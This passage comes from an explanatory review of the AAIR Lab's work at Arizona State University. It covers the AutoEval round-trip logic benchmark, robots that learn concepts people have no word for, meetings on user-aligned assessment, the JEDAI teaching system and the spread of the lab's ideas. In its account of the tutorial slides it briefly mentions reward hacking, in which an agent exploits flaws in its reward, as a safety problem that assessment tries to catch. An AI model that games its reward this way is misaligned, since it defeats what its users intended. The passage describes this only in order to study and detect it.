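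Their benchmark, AutoEval (written ∀uto∃∨∧L), has a model translate a formal statement into English and the same model translate the English back. It then checks whether the two formal statements mean the same thing, which avoids the need to judge the English.

A grammar, here a set of rules for building formulas, generates the starting statement. One rule allows two shorter formulas to be joined by "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), and another allows a formula to be a single proposition. Applying the rules a few times might produce

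p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₁

where p₁ means "it is raining today" and p₂ means "it was sunny yesterday". The model might describe this as "It was sunny yesterday and it is raining today." AutoEval then clears the model's context, so that the model sees only the English sentence and the vocabulary, and asks for a formula. Suppose the answer is p₁ ∧ p₂. A theorem prover confirms that this is equivalent to the original, because stating p₁ twice adds nothing, and the model passes even though the formulas look different.

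If the model had answered p₁ ∨ p₂, it would have failed, because that formula is true on a rainy day after a cloudy one and the original is false.

A failed round trip does not show which step went wrong. The English may have been wrong, the model may have misread a correct sentence, or the English may have been ambiguous, as in "it is raining or it is windy and cold". Some failures are formatting errors. Models often misplaced parentheses, and GPT-4o sometimes repeated itself in regular expressions (patterns for matching text) until it ran out of space.

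Two errors can also cancel out, so that a model passes with a wrong English sentence. Karia and colleagues give the probability of this as

(1 − p_I)(1 − p_A) p_H

where p_I is the chance that the translation into English is right, p_A is the chance that the translation back is faithful to the English, and p_H is the chance that the second mistake happens to restore the original meaning. If the first two are 0.9 and the third is 0.1, the result is one in a thousand. Repeating the round trip makes it smaller still.

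This is reassuring only if p_H is small, and it may not be, because the same model makes both translations. A model that consistently swapped "and" and "or" in both directions would pass every time, even though its English was always wrong. Such a crude mistake is unlikely, but it is much more plausible that a model would consistently read ambiguous sentences in its own particular way. The researchers expect p_H to fall as models improve. As indirect evidence that false passes are rare, they note that AutoEval scores correlate with scores on other tests, at 0.7 or more for most of the formal-language benchmarks they tried.

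In the main experiment, the researchers gave 17 models about 85,000 different statements in propositional logic, first-order logic (which adds "for all" and "there exists") and regular expressions. Accuracy fell as the statements grew longer. On logical formulas with more than 20 operators, no model preserved the meaning more than half the time, apart from one simple class of formulas that the researchers had used to tune their prompts. Models were also poor at judging whether two formulas were equivalent unless the formulas were very short, which suggests that models of that time should not be used to check their own work. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, early models trained to reason at length, also failed to preserve meaning reliably in a smaller test of about 400 formulas.

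These scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025 and shouldn't be used to judge current ones. The benchmark should stay useful for longer, because its code is public and its grammar can generate new and longer formulas whenever models master the old ones. Theorem provers can't decide every equivalence in first-order logic, but they timed out on only 0.66% of the results.

The more important limitation is that every test starts with a formula and uses English that the model wrote. A warehouse manager starts with a request like "don't put fragile things under heavy ones", which leaves "fragile" and "heavy" undefined. A model could score perfectly on AutoEval and still turn that request into the wrong rule.

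### When the user has no word for it

Shah and colleagues count readability among the advantages of their robot's concepts, and support this with pictures of learned relations that resemble familiar ones such as "near the table" and "parallel planks". But Shah, Nagpal and Srivastava (2025) explain on the project page *From the Real World to Logic and Back* that they added the readable names themselves, for clarity. The robot represents each relation as a region of relative positions, and a person has to look at examples and recognize what they have in common. This is easy for planks. For a truck and its trailer, the most useful region might be a range of angles for which drivers have no word. The robot could still plan with that range, but its owner would have trouble reading the plan.

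Nayyar's options are easier to read because they use the engineer's variable names. Anyone can understand "passenger aboard", and someone with a map can understand "x between 2.5 and 5". PEARL can draw boundaries between states at any angle, so they can follow the outline of an obstacle. These boundaries may suit the agent better than rectangles, but they are harder to put into words.

A language model could describe such concepts in English, and a test like AutoEval could check whether the model can recover the original meaning from its own description. Passing that test would not show that a warehouse worker would understand the description in the same way.

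The interrogation methods avoid this problem by starting with predicates the user already knows. Verma and colleagues also tested their capability descriptions on people, whereas Nayyar and Srivastava measured only how many tasks their agent solved. Researchers could connect the two approaches by showing users a set of scenes, asking which ones they would call "stacked", and measuring how closely their answers match one of the robot's learned regions. A close match would justify giving the region that name. Without one, the user would have to learn a new concept, which counts as additional training under P2.

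## Meetings, teaching and use by others

Since 2024, Srivastava has helped organize four meetings on how users can find out what an AI system can safely do, the first three with Verma. One meeting, a tutorial, used the name "user-driven capability assessment", and the other three used "user-aligned assessment".

### Four meetings

| Meeting | Date and place | Organizers |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI Spring Symposium | March 25–27, 2024, Stanford | Pulkit Verma, Rohan Chitnis, Georgios Fainekos, Hazem Torfah, Siddharth Srivastava |
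| AAAI tutorial | February 26, 2025, Philadelphia | Srivastava, Verma |
| IJCAI workshop | August 17, 2025, Montreal | Verma, YooJung Choi, Fainekos, Srivastava, Torfah |
| Dagstuhl Seminar 26051 | January 25–30, 2026, Germany | Choi, Fainekos, Srivastava, Torfah |

Chitnis came from Meta AI and Fainekos from Toyota's North American research division. Torfah is at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and Choi is Srivastava's colleague at ASU. Chitnis also led the work on GLIB, the earlier method that QACE was designed to outperform.

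The symposium was one of eight that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran at Stanford that week. Its topic was how to check that an adaptive AI system follows the rules when the rules, the user's goals, the surroundings and the system itself may all change after deployment. The AAIR Lab lists four invited speakers on the symposium's website. Sanjit Seshia (Berkeley) and Sriram Sankaranarayanan (Colorado) work in formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove properties of systems. Seshia spoke about designing self-driving vehicles with provable guarantees, and Sankaranarayanan spoke about using an agent's goals to predict what it will do next. Sriraam Natarajan (Texas) presented learning algorithms that request advice from people. Kamalika Chaudhuri (San Diego and Meta) spoke about image models that memorize private training data, a problem that the lab's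 planning models don't cover.

Srivastava argued in his own talk that safety requires continual assessment by users as well as verification, according to Arizona State University's *Siddharth Srivastava plans new AI symposium*. Verma and Srivastava also wrote the only published summary of the discussions, a section of AAAI's report on the 2024 symposia by Coates, Goswami and colleagues. Participants disagreed about using language models to explain other systems built on language models, because the explanations could be uninformative. Most agreed that researchers should be careful about trusting such output. Many talks dealt with the gap between the objectives developers train for and what users want, which may change over time. The summary records no agreed method or standard.

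The half-day tutorial explained how this kind of assessment differs from ordinary verification. In their slides, Srivastava and Verma, in *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, start with a conventional example in which a designer supplies a car's control program, a model of its environment and a property to check, such as a speed between 0 and 20. A household robot is different because the user sets the task later, the robot works out its own behavior, and an update may change how it does so. Things can then go wrong in four places:

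1. The user's words may not express what the user wants.
2. The robot's formal objective may not match the words.
3. The robot's planned behavior may not serve the objective.
4. The real outcome may differ from the planned one.

The slides link these gaps to familiar safety problems, including side effects and reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward. Srivastava and Verma describe user-driven assessment as covering the whole chain, but the lab's algorithms cover only part of it. They observe what a robot does after receiving an instruction, so they can detect when it misinterprets the instruction or carries it out badly, but not when the user asked for the wrong thing.

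Much of the tutorial covered other groups' methods, including programs that learn from recordings. If every package in the recordings is brown, such a program may infer that the robot can only unload brown packages, which is a good reason to run experiments instead. The second half of the slides also shows how many queries DAAISy saves after an update. Srivastava and Verma report that when half of an agent's model had changed, DAAISy needed 6.5 queries instead of 15 on the small Gripper problem, and 61 instead of 316 on Rovers, the largest problem tested.

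Verma (2025), in *IJCAI 2025 Workshop on User-Aligned Assessment of Adaptive AI Systems*, repeated the symposium's question almost word for word for the workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The topics included agents based on language models, systems that assess themselves, and ways to enforce regulation. IJCAI's *User-Aligned Assessment of Adaptive AI Systems* tentatively lists the speakers as Chuchu Fan of MIT, the AI safety researcher David Krueger, Michael Littman of Brown University and Ruqi Zhang of Purdue. The workshop was non-archival, which left authors free to publish their papers elsewhere, so there are no proceedings to show what resulted from it.

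Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany, hosts week-long seminars for invited researchers. Its *Seminar Calendar* lists Srivastava as one of the four organizers of the seminar *User-Aligned Assessment of AI Systems*. Schloss Dagstuhl lists 34 participants, a broader group than the earlier speakers. They include the planning researchers Malte Helmert and Bernhard Nebel, the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, and staff from Lockheed Martin, Nissan and UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit that studies product safety.

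The seminar set out eight questions. One was what interfaces new AI systems should provide so that others can assess them after deployment, which Srivastava had already tried to answer in his 2021 paper. Another was when a non-expert would need to assess a system at all. The lab's papers mostly assume that need exists, and a convincing list of cases would help justify the whole program.

As of November 23, 2026, the seminar's page had no report or summary of conclusions. These reports are slow to appear. For example, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Reports, Volume 15, Issue 11* (2026), which covers seminars from November 2025, came out on July 28, 2026.

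Lab members also helped run workshops on Generalization in Planning, the field in which Karia started out. Verma's news page lists one he organized at IJCAI-ECAI 2022 with Karia, Yuqian Jiang and Jendrik Seipp, and another at NeurIPS 2023 with Srivastava, Aviv Tamar and Felipe Trevizan.

### Teaching beginners with JEDAI

The lab's teaching system, JEDAI ("JEDAI Explains Decision-Making AI"), lets a beginner program a robot by joining blocks on a screen. Each block is one high-level action, such as picking up a can. *JEDAI* (Shah, Verma and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which won the best-demonstration award at AAMAS 2022, a conference on autonomous agents.

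JEDAI checks the student's plan against a planning model of the robot. If the plan works, a motion planner computes the arm and wheel movements, and a simulated robot carries them out. If the student tells the robot to put the blue can on the counter before picking it up, JEDAI explains that the robot isn't holding the can. The first version used the student's plan to estimate what the student believed about the robot, and tailored its explanation to those beliefs. It explained only one mistake at a time, because several at once might overwhelm a beginner.

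A later version, JEDAI.Ed, checks the plan as the student attaches each block and can explain more than one mistake. In *Using Explainable AI and Hierarchical Planning for Outreach with Robots*, Karia, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the explanations into plain English. Conventional planning software, not the language model, decides what went wrong. The language model could still distort an explanation while rewording it. Karia's AutoEval benchmark measures this kind of error, though these explanations are much shorter than the formulas that caused most trouble there.

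JEDAI.Ed also chooses exercises to suit the student. Every action starts with a score of zero, which rises by one when the student uses the action correctly without a hint and falls by one otherwise. To create the next exercise, the software searches for a sequence of actions with a low total score that includes at least one the student finds difficult. A student who keeps telling the robot to pick things up while its gripper is full will get more practice at picking things up.

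The researchers tested JEDAI.Ed against the original JEDAI with 43 university students who had no background in computer science. They discarded one response and split the other 42 evenly between the systems. Each student had 12 minutes of training on three café deliveries, then up to 12 minutes for a harder delivery that required at least 16 instructions.

| Result | JEDAI.Ed | JEDAI |
|---|---|---|
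| More curious about AI and robots | 95% | 71% |
| Found it easier to instruct a robot | 95% | 71% |
| Found the interface intuitive | 66% | 28% |
| Average rating of the explanations (0 to 4) | 3.38 | 2.42 |
| Failed to solve the test task | 4 | 3 |

Students who solved the test task with JEDAI.Ed took about 235 seconds, 20% faster than those using JEDAI. But JEDAI.Ed did not help more people succeed. Four failed with it, and a fifth was not counted because of a software error. With 21 people in each group, a difference of one or two failures is too small to show that either system helped more people succeed.

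The researchers then gave 19 more students a version of JEDAI.Ed with random training exercises instead of tailored ones. These students took about as long as the original JEDAI group, which suggests that the time saved came mainly from the choice of exercises. The better interface and fuller explanations seem to have made the system more pleasant to use, but not noticeably faster.

This study is the closest the lab has come to measuring E5, how easy a system is to learn. About 90% of the JEDAI.Ed group said they understood the robot's abilities and limits better afterward, but this is their own assessment. The main significance tests also compare each group's ratings with a neutral answer, so they don't establish that one system was better than the other. The test task is better evidence, because a 16-step plan works only if it respects the robot's limits. But the live error messages may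 have helped students find a working plan. A stronger test would turn the messages off and ask students to predict which plans the robot could carry out.

The lab also took JEDAI.Ed to two high schools, where about 90 students tried it in hour-long sessions. Karia and colleagues report that most finished every task without supervision. The video of the robot lagged over the schools' network connections, and some users in the trials didn't realize that a plan had to begin at the block marked "Start".

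JEDAI needs a correct model of the robot that someone has already written. It can teach a student that the robot holds one can at a time because an engineer put that rule into the model. In the 2021 paper, Shah and colleagues suggested connecting JEDAI to the lab's interrogation methods so that it could teach people about an agent whose limits nobody had written down. That combination would come much closer to principle P2, but JEDAI.Ed still uses ready-made environments.

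### Uptake outside the lab

Former students have carried the lab's ideas to several other institutions. After finishing his doctorate in 2024, Verma joined Julie Shah's Interactive Robotics Group at MIT. He told AIhub in *Interview with Pulkit Verma* (2024) that he was working on how to explain an AI system to its human coworkers. One result was a 2025 workshop paper with Shah, described in the tutorial slides. In it, Verma and Shah kept the lab's focus on readable models but questioned the choice of PDDL. They compared it with alternatives such as temporal logic, which can state rules like "never enter the kitchen before noon", and asked which notation suits which user.

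Pulkit Verma is now an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. His profile at the institute's Centre for Responsible AI (CERAI) lists a NeurIPS 2026 paper with Julie Shah, Chuchu Fan and others on explaining neural networks through concepts. It also lists a 2026 workshop paper with Srivastava, Bramblett, Karia and Choi on how far an agent's capabilities generalize, so his collaboration with the lab continues. His own HAILS Group has ten students, and its research areas include safe AI and learning action models.

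Naman Shah moved to Brown University as a postdoctoral researcher and then to the Allen Institute for AI. At Brown he helped supervise SkillWrapper, which Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025) present as a way to describe a robot's existing skills so that a planner can combine them. Like Shah's doctoral work, SkillWrapper invents its own predicates, but a foundation model proposes them, whereas LAMP finds them in the geometry of recorded movements. According to the paper, the foundation model also proposes sequences of skills for the robot to try, and the system learns from the results. This resembles the lab's preference for choosing experiments over waiting for recordings. A model trained on human language may also be more likely to propose relations that people have words for, which would help with the naming problem that LAMP leaves open.

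All this shows that the ideas are useful to the people who developed them and to their new colleagues. Adoption by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence, particularly if the group ran one of the lab's algorithms on its own problems or used one as a baseline. A citation alone is much weaker evidence. For example, *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, AAAI 2026) addresses a problem close to the lab's. Its program learns a planning model from sequences of images, without labels for the actions between them. Neural networks predict the states and actions, and an optimization program periodically corrects inconsistent predictions. The program recovered the right model in all six test settings.

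Xi and colleagues cite Verma's work on discovering capabilities and Shah's on robot concepts as complementary parts of a complete system for building planning models. They don't use algorithms from either or compare their results with the lab's. The influence is modest, but the citations show that planning researchers in Australia and France know this work and consider it relevant.

The evidence that industry or government uses the lab's methods is weaker still. Employees of Meta and Toyota helped organize the meetings, and Lockheed Martin and Nissan sent researchers to Dagstuhl. UL Research Institutes is perhaps the most interesting participant, because its sister organization writes safety standards for products. But a company can send someone to a seminar out of curiosity, and neither AAAI's report on the symposium nor Dagstuhl's seminar page describes a company, standards body or regulator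 using the lab's methods to assess a product.

Srivastava's total citation count would be a poor measure of the lab's influence because it includes citations of earlier work, such as his doctoral research at Massachusetts on generalized planning, which researchers in that field still build on. Neither new citations of that research nor attendance at the Generalization in Planning workshops shows whether anyone has taken up black-box assessment. A fairer count would start with the 2019 interrogation paper and exclude papers written by the lab's members, former students and co-authors.
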